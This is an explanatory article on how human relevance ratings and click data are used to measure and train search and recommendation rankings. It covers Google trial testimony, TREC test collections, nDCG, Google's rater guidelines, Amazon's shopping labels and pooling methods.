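# Human ratings and user behaviour as training data for search and recommendation systems

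## What relevance labels are and how ranking uses them

A relevance label, or rating, is a recorded human judgement of how well a result serves a search query. Search companies such as Google and Microsoft pay raters to make these judgements using written instructions. Companies that recommend videos, products or posts collect similar judgements, often by surveying their users. Engineers use ratings to check how good a ranked list is and to train the ranking model, the program that scores each candidate result to determine the order users see. They combine ratings with a much larger record of what users click, watch and abandon.

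The method goes back to experiments that a librarian ran in England around 1960, and researchers worked on it for decades before Google existed. Much of what outsiders know about its present use comes from the US government's 2020 antitrust case against Google, in which executives and expert witnesses testified about how the company ranks pages.

### From hundreds of billions of pages to ten

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified about the ranking process in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). The web holds trillions of pages, many of them spam. Google copies the part it considers useful into an index of hundreds of billions of documents. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages on which each word occurs.

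A typical query matches millions of pages, and Google's search system has a fraction of a second to answer, so it retrieves only tens of thousands of documents from the index. A quick scoring step cuts these to several hundred. The system then ranks those with its best scoring functions and shows the user the top ten or so.

If retrieval misses the right page, no later step can bring it back. The early steps therefore have to avoid losing good pages, while the last step has to put a short list in the right order.

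The scoring draws on several hundred signals, which are measurable facts about a page, a query or the match between them. Nayak named the words on the page and where they occur, the links that point to it and their text, the page's age, and the user's location. Since 2015 some signals have come from neural networks that estimate how relevant a document is to a query. Google combines these estimates with the other signals in a larger ranking function, rather than letting the networks do all the ranking, because its engineers want to be able to find out why a result went wrong.

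A recommendation system narrows its choices in much the same way, but it works from the user's history (what they watched, bought or followed) and the circumstances of the visit, such as the time and the device, instead of a typed query. Methods that need little computation first select a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from a catalogue that may hold millions. These include items similar to ones the user liked, items popular with similar users, and new posts from accounts the user follows. A ranking model then scores each candidate for that particular user, and a final pass typically removes duplicates and adds some variety. Human rating is harder without a query, because a stranger can judge whether a page answers a question about pharmacies more easily than whether somebody else would enjoy a video.

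### A rating belongs to a query and a result together

In search, raters judge each page together with a query, because relevance depends on both. The same page can deserve the top rating for one query and the bottom rating for another.

An example from Nayak's testimony shows why most scales have more than two grades. For the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. After an update, it returned a page on whether a friend or relative may collect a patient's medicine. On a scale from 0 to 3, a rater might give the first page a 1 and the second a 3. If the only options were "relevant" and "not relevant", the rater might well have marked both pages as relevant, and the improvement would not have appeared in the data.

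Judging the pair can also require context. People who search for "Bank of America" on a computer mostly want the bank's home page, while on a phone they are more likely to want a nearby cash machine. People looking for laptop reviews need this year's pages, but a ten-year-old turkey recipe may be better than a new one. Raters have to guess what the searcher wants, and companies write rating guidelines largely so that different raters make similar guesses.

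### Measuring a ranking and training one

Ratings have two uses, and public arguments about Google often run them together.

To measure a ranking, a company draws a sample of queries, collects ratings for the results and combines them into a single number. Google's number is the information satisfaction (IS) score, which runs from 0 to 100. Google combines the ratings for each query first and then across the whole sample. The measurement does not change the ranking, but engineers may use it to decide whether to keep a proposed change.

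To train a ranking model, engineers give a learning program many examples of queries, results and ratings. The program adjusts the model until the model's scores fit the raters' judgements. The model then scores queries and pages that no rater has seen.

Trial evidence shows that Google uses ratings to train and tune parts of its ranking system as well as to measure results. On its public page *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, Google states that ratings "do not directly impact ranking" and that they help it benchmark the quality of results. But Nayak testified that three of Google's main ranking models, RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, use both search logs and raters' scores. Douglas Oard, a professor who testified in rebuttal to Google's expert, lists six components whose training or tuning involves ratings in his slides, *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023).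 One is Navboost, which is built mainly on clicks but has parameters that Google sets by trying to maximise IS ratings. Oard was arguing against Google, but he adapted the list from a slide in Google's own defence, so there is little reason to doubt it. According to notes of an interview with a Google engineer, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google fits most of its signals by regression, a standard statistical method, on data that include page content, clicks and raters' labels.

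Google's statement is still true in the narrow sense that a rater's low rating of a page does not directly lower that page's ranking. The rating becomes one of many examples used to train a model that scores every page.

Human ratings now also have some indirect influence on what a chatbot tells its users. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that set the remedies in the Google case, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a system called FastSearch. It picks out web results quickly using signals from RankEmbed, whose training data include human ratings, and Google's Gemini models draw on those results when they write an answer.

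Using the same kind of rating for both training and measurement can cause problems. Google's expert had measured a gap of about 3.9 IS points between Google and Microsoft's Bing. Oard objected that the true gap was smaller because Google trains on IS ratings and Bing does not, so Google was "teaching to the test". The usual precaution is to keep the queries used for measurement out of the training data. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but it does not correct for habits that raters share. According to an internal Google document that Oard quoted, raters undervalue fresh results for queries that need them. A model trained on such ratings would tend to undervalue fresh pages too, and an IS score from the same raters would not reveal the fault.

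### Explicit and behavioural feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives because a company asked for it, such as a rating or a survey answer. Behavioural feedback is what users do without anyone asking for their opinion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave as examples the link a user clicks, how long they hover over it, and how quickly they come back from the page.

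Explicit feedback is useful for questions that can't be answered from user behaviour, such as whether a page is reliable, and for long-tail queries, which are so rare that they get few or no clicks. The advantage of behavioural feedback is that it comes within minutes, in enormous quantities, from the people with the need.

Both ratings and user behaviour can be used to measure a ranking system or to train it. Google trains models on clicks as well as ratings, and it runs live experiments that show a change to a small share of users and record what they do. It does not treat those experiments as its main measure of quality, and Nayak gave clickbait as the reason. People click on a tempting headline even when the page behind it is poor. When Google demotes such pages, users may go looking for them, and the experiment shows a loss although the results have improved. He said that page quality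 is, at the margin, slightly negatively correlated with clicks. Google has an interest in playing down the value of clicks, because the government's case rested partly on its unmatched supply of them, but the clickbait problem does not depend on his account. Clicks have other known distortions, including position bias, which is users' tendency to click higher results because they are higher.

### Cranfield and TREC

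In the 1950s librarians argued fiercely about the best way to classify documents for retrieval, mostly from philosophy and anecdote. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR* (information retrieval), describes how Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, decided to hold a contest instead. Between 1958 and 1966 he ran two projects, both with card indexes and no computer.

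The first test compared four indexing schemes, with experts in each scheme doing the indexing and searching. Cleverdon wanted a definition of a right answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion of relevance. He asked a document's author to write down the question that had prompted the work, and he counted a search as a success if it found that document. Critics replied that the questions were artificial and that the test ignored whether the other documents a search returned were relevant.

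For the second project Cleverdon kept the questions, took the source documents out of the collection and asked judges which of the remaining documents were relevant. Earlier researchers had found it very difficult to get groups of judges to agree. Cranfield avoided the problem by giving each query to a single judge. Many librarians were shocked by the project's broad finding that searching for combinations of ordinary words, almost as they stood in the text, worked better than the elaborate artificial languages.

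The lasting product was the test collection, which Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, describes as having three parts: a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of information needs, and judgements of which documents answer which needs. Cranfield's had 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Once the judgements exist, anyone can score a new search method on the same material without going back to the judges. Karen Spärck Jones at Cambridge did this with the Cranfield data, which helped her develop a way of weighting words by how few documents contain them. Robertson reports that when she moved on to other collections, the weighting still worked but some of her results on grouping related words did not hold, an early sign that findings from one small set of documents might not apply to others.

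By 1990 researchers were dissatisfied that groups used different data and measures, and companies that sold search services doubted that results on so few documents would carry over to their own, far larger collections. In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a large collection. NIST added a workshop, and the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began in 1992. Its standard collections hold 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics. No judge could read all of that, so NIST's judges look only at the documents the competing systems ranked highest, a shortcut called pooling.

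A fixed collection also lets researchers measure progress. Scores from different years of TREC are not comparable, because the test material changes. The developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, therefore kept a frozen copy of the version they had entered in each of the first eight TRECs and ran every version on every collection. According to Voorhees, the later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest ones. TREC still runs every year. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports on the December 2025 meeting, and NIST's *Call for Participation* set the next round for February to November 2026.

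Commercial search engines adopted the combination of queries, documents and judgements, but they cannot keep these fixed because the web and what people search for change daily. Companies therefore have to keep buying new ratings.

### Scoring a ranked list with nDCG

Cranfield and TREC relied mainly on two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. In their basic form, both treat relevance as binary and ignore the order of the retrieved documents. But order matters a good deal to someone looking at ten results, and graded ratings record degrees of relevance that binary labels omit.

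Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, uses both the grades and the order. It is a score from 0 to 1 for a ranked list, highest when the best-rated results come first. Each result earns a gain that depends on its rating, and a discount reduces the gain according to how far down the list the result stands. In a common version the sum is

DCG = Σ (2^rating − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

Suppose a search engine returns three results, and raters have given them 3, 0 and 2, in that order.

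| Rank | Rating | Gain (2^rating − 1) | Discount (log₂(rank + 1)) | Gain ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The DCG is 8.5. The best possible order, 3, 2, 0, has a DCG of 7 + 3/1.585 + 0, or 8.89. Dividing 8.5 by 8.89 gives an nDCG of 0.96. The useless result in second place lowers the score only slightly because the best result is still first. Reversing the ideal order to 0, 2, 3 reduces the DCG to 5.39 and the nDCG to 0.61.

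The formula reflects design choices. For example, because it uses a power of two to calculate gain, one result rated 3 earns more than two results rated 2 before any discount (7 against 6). A company that preferred two decent answers to one excellent one would want a different gain.

If the ideal is computed only from the results shown, three results all rated 1 score a perfect 1.0 in any order, because no rearrangement could improve them. Evaluators therefore usually compute the ideal from every rated document for the query, including those the system didn't show, so that leaving out a good page lowers the score. They then average the scores over many queries.

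Google's IS score also discounts results by position, but more steeply than nDCG. Oard's slides give the weights in the version that covers the top five results as 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. nDCG's logarithmic discount would give the fifth result a weight of nearly 0.4.

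## Deciding what raters should judge and writing their instructions

A measure such as nDCG treats the ratings as correct. If raters give short answers high ratings, a list full of short answers will score well, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to rank them higher. So somebody has to decide in advance what a good result is, and define it clearly enough for thousands of raters to apply.

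Google publishes its instructions for raters as the 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025). Pandu Nayak told the court in 2023 that the guidelines are "our product spec", a description of what the company wants search to be. He said Google makes them public to be open about its aims and to guide people who run websites (transcript published by The Capitol Forum, 2023). Google wants results that are relevant and, where possible, from reliable sources. It sets yearly targets for the IS score, which covers both aims, and for a separate measure of page quality.

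John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, wrote in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". The trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2026) replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Site owners can't use the guidelines to predict a page's position, but the guidelines determine which pages raters will mark as good, and Google's ranking models learn partly from those ratings.

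### Page Quality

Google's raters use two scales. The first, Page Quality, involves no query. The rater receives a web address, explores the page and its site, and decides how well the page achieves its purpose. The grades are Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest, with a half step between neighbours, for nine positions in total.

The rater starts by working out why the page exists. A page meant to deceive or harm people gets the Lowest rating, however polished it is. For any other page, the rater considers the main content (the article, video or calculator that serves the page's purpose), the reputation of the site and the author, and how trustworthy the page is.

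Google doesn't consider any type of page better than another. It accepts that a joke or celebrity gossip can be excellent of its kind, and one of its examples of a top-quality page is an error message from a publication famous for its cartoons. The page tells visitors that the address no longer exists and includes an original cartoon.

Google requires raters to research a site's reputation in every Page Quality task. Raters search for the site's name while excluding results from the site itself, and they trust independent sources over the site's own claims. For example, a rater may find a news report of fraud by a shop whose site looks respectable. Small sites often have no reputation to find, and raters shouldn't hold that against them.

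Google uses the abbreviation E-E-A-T for trust, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Trust matters most, and the other three are evidence for it. Someone who has used a product has experience of it, an electrician has expertise in wiring, and the government's passport office is the authority on renewing a passport. A dishonest page is untrustworthy even if its creator has these qualities, and Google gives the example of a financial scam by a highly experienced scammer.

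Raters who can't decide between two grades must choose the lower one. The rule should make raters more consistent, though it also pushes scores down a little.

Google sets a stricter standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, or harm society. Topics that could harm society include elections and trust in public institutions. Raters ask whether a careful person would look for an expert to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, music awards do not, and weather forecasts fall in between. In clear cases, even mild inaccuracies can count heavily against a page, and medical advice must agree with established expert consensus.

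Raters can still give a high grade to personal experience on these topics, such as a forum where patients describe how they cope with treatment for liver cancer. But a comparison of the treatments, with life expectancy under each, should come from experts.

### Needs Met

Unlike the first scale, the second, Needs Met, depends on the query. The rater judges how well a result would serve the people who typed that query in a particular country and language.

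| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific thing that almost every searcher wanted |
| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for any reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result for a reasonable reading, or a helpful one for an unlikely reading |
| Fails to Meet | A result that serves almost nobody |

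Google (2023) simplified the wording of these definitions in November 2023, when it also added guidance on forums and short videos.

Most queries can't have a Fully Meets result. "Amazon" can, because nearly everyone who types it wants the shop's website. "Knitting" is too broad, since some people want patterns and others want videos, and there is no official source. "Ada" is ambiguous. It may refer to the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association or the American Diabetes Association, and none of these meanings dominates.

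Google distinguishes four broad intents behind a query:

- In a *Know* query the searcher wants information. If most people would agree on an answer that fits in a sentence or two, such as Barack Obama's height, Google calls it *Know Simple*.
- In a *Do* query the searcher wants to accomplish something, such as paying a parking ticket.
- In a *Website* query the searcher wants a particular site or page.
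- In a *Visit-in-person* query the searcher wants a place nearby, such as a petrol station.

Many queries have more than one possible intent. Someone who types "walmart" may want the online shop or the nearest branch, so raters can give a good result for either a rating of Highly Meets.

Raters sometimes judge an answer on the results page instead of a web page. Google often shows these answers in a box, such as one with the weather or a calculation. If most people would read the box and stop there, the rater grades only the box.

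### One query, three results

Google discusses the query "is egg salad healthy" in the guidelines. The searcher wants to know about calories, fat and ingredients. Suppose a search engine returns these three pages.

| Result | Page Quality | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital dietitian's detailed article on the calories and fat in egg salad | High or Highest | Highly Meets |
| A carefully tested egg salad recipe from a respected cookery magazine, with no nutritional information | High or Highest | Slightly Meets or Fails to Meet |
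| An unsigned page that rewords another site's calorie table and adds nothing | Lowest | Slightly Meets |

The recipe page is excellent, but it answers the query poorly. Google tells raters that a recipe without nutritional information is not a reasonable result for this query, even though the searcher may want a recipe afterwards. The page deserves either the lowest or the second-lowest grade, depending on how unlikely the rater thinks it is that anyone wanted a recipe, so two careful raters could grade it differently.

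The third page contains the figure the searcher needs, so it has some use. It still gets the lowest quality grade because nearly all of it is somebody else's work, with no added value.

If the query were "egg salad recipe", the magazine page's Needs Met rating would rise to Highly Meets, but its Page Quality rating would not change. A ranking based on Page Quality alone could put the recipe first for both queries.

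### How Google has rewritten the guidelines

Outsiders first saw Google's rater guidelines through leaks in 2008, 2011 and 2012. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), Google published a 43-page abridgement in 2013 and the full text in November 2015. Google acknowledges that it makes some changes to address problems it has found in its search results, so the editions are a rough record of those problems.

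In the best-known case, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Guardian* in December 2016 that Google's first result for "did the holocaust happen" was a page of Holocaust denial on the white supremacist site Stormfront. The page was about the subject of the query, so raters judging only topical relevance would have had little reason to mark it down.

Google adjusted its ranking that month. In March 2017 it gave raters an "Upsetting-Offensive" flag, with Holocaust denial as an example of when to apply it. In April Ben Gomes, a senior Google search engineer, wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries were returning offensive or clearly misleading content. He said the company had given raters more detailed examples of such pages.

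Google changed the ranking before it changed the instructions, so the new instructions can't have caused the first repair. They were useful later, because raters now had grounds to rate such pages lower.

In the current edition, raters judge these pages on the Page Quality scale. Google uses Stormfront's home page as an example of a page that should be rated Lowest, and it names Holocaust victims among the groups against whom a page must not promote hatred. A historical documentary that includes speeches by Nazi leaders is acceptable because its purpose is to inform.

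In January 2025 Google revised its rater guidelines to address mass-produced pages, many of them written with AI, and the document grew from 170 to 181 pages. According to the change log in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, Google updated the sections on Low and Lowest pages to match its existing spam policies. Rijo notes that the guidelines also defined generative AI for the first time.

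Under these rules, raters give the Lowest rating to sites that produce pages in bulk with no original content or added value, whether people or machines wrote them. A strong suspicion of mass production after looking at several pages of the site is enough, and raters don't have to prove that a machine was involved. Using AI is not a fault in itself, and Google gives the example of original artwork that someone made with AI tools and a lot of effort.

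One example given for the Lowest rating is an article about praying mantises that starts calling them "praying mollies" and states that no snakes are poisonous. That article is easy to grade, but a fluent machine-written article without such errors is much harder because a reader can't see how much effort went into it.

The 11 September 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines is 182 pages long, one more than the previous edition. Google called it a "minor update" in a statement to Search Engine Land, reported in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The edition revised the definitions of topics held to stricter standards and added examples of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for its results pages. Marie Haynes (2025), a search consultant, counted three of these examples, one that Slightly Meets the searcher's need and two that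 fail to meet it.

She considers the additions significant, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) points out that they resemble older examples for other kinds of answer box. The method is the same, but raters now apply it to text that Google's own model generated, so a low rating may reflect a bad summary of good pages.

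The September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, according to Rijo. That month, Google added the guidelines' criteria for judging main content (effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy) to its advice for site owners, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*.

Publishing the criteria raters use helps honest site owners but also shows spammers what to fake. If raters look for a named author with relevant experience, a spammer can invent one. Google already lists AI-written articles with made-up author profiles among the deceptions that should receive its Lowest rating.

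### Amazon's four labels

Shopping allows a simpler scheme, because a product query usually names a thing and some of its properties. Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Shopping Queries Dataset*, released about 130,000 Amazon queries in English, Japanese and Spanish, with 2.6 million human judgements. Each judgement is one of four labels. For the query "steel water bottle" they would work like this:

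- *Exact*: a steel water bottle, which satisfies everything in the query.
- *Substitute*: a plastic water bottle, which misses one requirement but could do the same job.
- *Complement*: a bottle brush, which the shopper might buy to go with an exact match.
- *Irrelevant*: a frying pan.

Google's grades measure how much a result helps, while Amazon's labels describe how a product relates to the query. A rater can often choose a label by checking the product's properties against the query, with less guessing about what would satisfy the shopper. The labels don't show whether a bottle leaks or its seller is honest, but a shop can learn about those from reviews and returns.

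The labels are categories, so they must be given numerical values before nDCG can be calculated. Reddy and colleagues gave the four labels gains of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. With these gains, an exact match in second place contributes 1/1.585, or 0.63, more than six times as much as a substitute in first place. If the labels were instead ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gain were calculated with the common formula 2^rating − 1, the exact match in second place would contribute 4.4 and the substitute in first place 3.

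The raters' judgements are the same in both calculations. The first set of gains gives a substitute almost no value. That suits a shopper who wants one particular model, but it undervalues the substitute for a shopper who would happily take the plastic bottle.

### Grades and side-by-side comparisons

Raters commonly either grade each result or compare two lists of results for the same query in a side-by-side test. One list typically comes from the current system and the other from a version that engineers want to try. Google uses both formats on a large scale and ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, according to Rijo.

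A grade's great advantage is that engineers can reuse it. It applies to one query and one result, so it remains valid if a new ranking moves the page from eighth place to second, unless the page or the meaning of the query has changed. Grading ten results takes ten judgements, while comparing every pair of them would take 45. Comparing two whole lists takes only one judgement, but it applies only to those two lists, so a third version of the ranking needs new comparisons.

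Grading each result separately misses whatever depends on the other results in the list. "Mercury" commonly means either the planet or the chemical element, and Google tells raters that a search engine should offer a diverse set of results for such a query. But ten very good pages about the planet could each earn Highly Meets, which would give the list a perfect nDCG. A rater who compared that list with one covering both meanings could easily see that the element was missing.

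Grades are also coarse, so two pages may both deserve Highly Meets even though nearly everyone would prefer one of them. A direct comparison records that preference, and it doesn't require raters to agree on the boundary between Moderately Meets and Highly Meets.

A rater's preference between two result lists doesn't show whether either list is good, because a bad ranking can win every comparison against a terrible one. It also doesn't show which result decided the choice, so it is a poor basis for teaching a model to score individual pages. Raters can also favour a list because it looks fuller or because it is on the left. Swapping the sides at random corrects for the preference for the left side, but not for the preference for fuller lists.

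For these reasons, grades suit training data and long-term tracking, while comparisons are more useful for evaluating a change to the whole results page.

### Guessing what a stranger wanted

Whichever rating format a company chooses, the rater is not the person who searched, and may have only the word "mercury" and the name of a country to go on. The searcher could have been a pupil with homework on the planets or a driver looking for Mercury, the insurance company. TREC avoids much of this problem because the person who writes an information need usually also judges the documents.

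The usual response is to give raters more context. Google tells them the language and country and, in some tasks, shows the searcher's location on a map. Location matters for a query like "verbena", which may mean a popular restaurant in Austin, Texas, but means only the plant in Flint, Michigan. Raters look up queries they don't understand and hand the task back if that doesn't help. They assume that "iphone" means the latest model unless the query indicates otherwise. Google also instructs them to set aside their own opinions, religion and politics and to represent people in their area.

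A company can go further and describe the searcher's intent in a sentence, as Google does for the examples in its guidelines. This makes the raters' job easier, but the description is itself a guess. If it is wrong, the raters will agree on the wrong ratings. High agreement therefore shows that they followed the description, but it is weak evidence that the description matches what real searchers want.

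Ratings can also become circular, because raters research unfamiliar queries with a search engine, often Google, and the results shape their idea of what people want. Google warns raters that its results may not show every meaning of a query, and that a page doesn't deserve a high rating just because it appears at the top.

Google chose to simplify some of the context in which raters judge results. Its expert witness, Edward Fox, testified that the company decided some years ago to run all its rater experiments with the mobile presentation, according to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice. The government's side objected that this understated the quality of Bing, which a 2020 document in evidence described as comparable to Google on desktop computers.

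According to The Capitol Forum's transcript, Nayak recalled an older study in which about 6% of queries leaned towards mobile users' needs and another 6% towards desktop users', with the rest roughly the same on both. If those figures still hold, showing raters the mobile view makes little difference to how they judge intent for most queries, but it could mislead them about the small share where desktop users want something else. The study doesn't settle the government's objection, because the same results can also look better or worse on a larger screen.

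Extra context helps most when other people can tell from the query what the searcher needs. For example, a rater can understand what someone searching for "lewis county non emergency number" wants, and can check whether the number is right.

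## Choosing which results to have rated, and how often

Even a large company can pay for ratings of only a tiny fraction of the query and page pairs it might show, so it has to choose which results to have rated. Suppose it can afford 100,000 ratings. It could have 100 results rated for each of 1,000 queries, or two for each of 50,000. It could also have three people rate every pair, but it would then cover a third as many pairs.

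### Sampling queries from real traffic

Search companies draw queries from their logs so that the ratings reflect what people search for. Taking only the most frequent queries leaves out the rare ones. Drawing searches at random is fairer because each query's chance of selection matches its share of traffic. The sample will include some rare queries, but almost never a particular one. If a query occurs twice in a log of a billion searches, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including it. A class of queries that makes up one search in 10,000, such as questions about an uncommon disease, would supply about one query in that sample, which is too few to show whether the system handles them well.

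A common remedy is to split the log into groups, sample each group separately, and weight the groups by their share of traffic when calculating an overall score. The *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) describes a simple split, in which the organisers divided 477 queries into those with at least ten words and those with fewer, then drew equal numbers from each group for judging.

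Filters also affect which queries end up in the sample. Microsoft built MS MARCO, a public dataset that many researchers use to train and test ranking models, from real Bing queries. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dataset's makers kept only the 10–20% of English queries that a short passage might answer. They meant to exclude queries such as "youtube", "buy xbox live" and "beef wellington recipe". A good score on MS MARCO is therefore weak evidence of how well a system serves people who want a website or a shop.

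### Pooling, and what happens to unrated results

Once the queries are fixed, the standard way to choose results for rating is pooling, as at TREC:

1. Several search systems each return a ranked list for the query.
2. The organisers take the top results from each list, for example the top 100.
3. They merge these results and remove duplicates. The merged set is the pool.
4. Raters judge everything in the pool, without knowing which system found what.
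5. When the organisers score a system, they count every result outside the pool as irrelevant.

TREC's 1999 collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, so judging every document for every query would have taken more than 26 million judgements. NIST instead pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 submitted rankings and judged only those, which took 86,830 judgements (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*).

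Step 5 assumes that a document missed by many different systems probably isn't relevant. When this is wrong, a new system loses points for finding something good. Suppose the older systems found pages A, B and C, which raters gave 3, 2 and 0. A new system also finds page D, which deserves a 3 but has no rating.

| Ranking | nDCG with D counted as 0 | nDCG after a rater gives D a 3 |
|---|---|---|
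| Old system: A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| New system: D, A, B | 0.67 | 1.00 |

One missing rating is enough to make the better system look much worse.

How often this happens in practice depends on the pool. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues tested a bad case in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020). They used the rankings research groups submitted to a 2019 TREC track, some from traditional systems that mostly match words and some from neural networks. They built pools from the top ten results of about half the traditional rankings, then used those pools to order the neural systems by quality. They compared this order with the one from the full pool using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

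For passage search, when they scored the neural systems by nDCG, tau was 0.57 with pools built from traditional rankings and 0.87 with pools built from other neural systems. They also tried mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant result is at the top, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. Tau was then almost zero with the traditional pools, so the order was no better than random. But only 11 traditional rankings were available, and pools made from half of them are very small.

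Voorhees and colleagues found that missing ratings did almost no harm to the 1999 collection. They ran three neural systems and two keyword systems on it, added older rankings that NIST had never pooled, and had assessors judge the 3,842 unrated documents from these rankings. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them left the order of the systems nearly unchanged, with tau above 0.99. The original pools were deep and varied, and included rankings that people had produced partly by hand. However, two of the three neural systems scored in the bottom half of all the systems compared, so the experiment can't show how accurately the collection would score a much better system.

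A search company can avoid much of the problem by paying for more ratings. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) says that commercial services try to rate every result down to a chosen position, and to rate new results as they appear. Researchers who use a fixed collection usually can't afford this, though some now use a language model to rate the results that people haven't.

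### One marked passage per query

MS MARCO is an extreme case of missing ratings, because Microsoft first designed it for a different task. Crowd workers saw a Bing query with up to ten passages, wrote an answer in their own words, and marked the passages they had used. Nobody asked them to find every good passage, or the best one. Researchers later treated the marked passages as the right answers for ranking. Of the 6,980 queries that researchers use to check their models, 94% have only one marked passage and none has more than four. The public leaderboard used mean reciprocal rank, so a system got a perfect score on a query only if it ranked a marked passage first.

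Arabzadeh and colleagues noticed that their ranking model's top passage often looked better than the marked one. For the query "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the marked passage gave only the leader's steps and referred to a missing diagram. The model's top passage described the basic box step in full.

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared two passages for each of the 6,980 queries. Every ten real comparisons were mixed with three gold questions, which had known answers, and anyone who got one wrong had their work discarded. The model's top passage differed from the marked passage for 5,112 queries, and workers preferred the model's passage for 58.6% of those. A system that always put the marked passage first would have had a perfect score, yet people would have preferred its first result less often than the model's.

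The comparisons were noisy, since only one worker judged each pair. When the model's top passage matched the original workers' choice, the new workers still preferred the model's second passage about a third of the time. But random mistakes move a result towards 50%, so they can't explain a preference of 58.6% over so many queries.

In a second experiment, for each of 500 queries, the researchers pooled the first results from leading systems with the marked passage and had workers compare every pair. The winner became the new right answer. The order near the top of the leaderboard changed considerably, and the system that had been third among those they tested came first. A system that always chose the original marked passage would now score 0.33, while the pooled systems scored between 0.47 and 0.58. The new answers somewhat favour the pooled systems, because a better passage that none of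 them ranked first could not win.

The original marks are still useful. Craswell and colleagues, who include makers of MS MARCO, report that scores based on them correlate well with scores from NIST's much fuller judgements. Over thousands of queries, one mark per query is enough to separate a good system from a poor one, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two very good ones.

### What later collections changed

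From 2019, TREC ran a yearly contest on MS MARCO's passages in which NIST's judges rated pooled results from 0 to 3. Rating each query's results more fully meant covering far fewer queries. In the first year, the budget covered 43 of the 200 test queries, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020).

In 2021 the organisers moved to a passage collection nearly 16 times larger. Many queries then had so many relevant passages that the judges used up their budget before finding a reasonably complete set. Craswell and colleagues describe how the organisers addressed this in 2022. The judges rated only one passage from each group of near-identical ones, and they stopped rating whole documents separately. After they had rated an initial pool, a learning program used their ratings to pick the 25 unrated passages most likely to be relevant. The judges rated those, and the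 cycle repeated.

A query entered the final set only if the judges had rated at least 150 passages for it and found more than three of them, but fewer than 40%, relevant. A higher share suggested that many relevant passages had not yet been found. Of 250 candidate queries, 76 met these conditions. The organisers are more confident that others can reuse these ratings fairly, but the set no longer represents even the short-answer part of Bing's traffic, because most queries with many good answers were removed.

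Arabzadeh and colleagues propose a cheaper method of keeping one best-known answer per query and asking people to compare it with any unrated passage that a system ranks first.

### Many queries or many ratings per query

For training a model, the evidence favours rating a few results for each of many queries over rating many results for each of a few queries. Yilmaz and Robertson (2009) examined this trade-off in *Deep versus shallow judgments in learning to rank*, and *Learning to Rank with Incomplete Relevance Judgments* gives a fuller account. The training data came from a commercial search engine and had 2,000 queries with about 350 rated documents each. The researchers reduced it by keeping either a random share of the queries with all their ratings, or every query with a random share of its ratings. At 10%, that means 200 queries with about 350 ratings each, or 2,000 queries with about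 35 each.

For the same total number of ratings, keeping all the queries, with fewer ratings for each, gave better rankings with both learning methods and on both quality measures tested. This is probably because a model learns little from the 300th rating for "knitting" that it didn't learn from the first 30, while a new query adds new words and a new kind of need. The gain was modest, with nDCG staying between about 0.58 and 0.64 throughout. The longer paper also reports that leaving unrated documents out of the training data tends to work better than labelling them irrelevant.

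The effect was much larger in a test with BERT, a neural language model. Iturra-Bocaz, Vo and Galuščáková (2025), in *Impact of Shallow vs. Deep Relevance Judgments on BERT-based Reranking Models*, trained it on 5,000 examples from MS MARCO. Mean reciprocal rank was 0.228 with 2,500 queries and two examples each, but only 0.117 with 50 queries and 100 examples each. An untrained keyword method scored 0.185. The difference may be exaggerated because the test queries, like the 2,500-query training set, had about one marked passage each.

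If effort is measured by counting ratings, covering more queries also seems to take less time than it does. A rater has to work out what each new query means, and can then judge further results for it more quickly.

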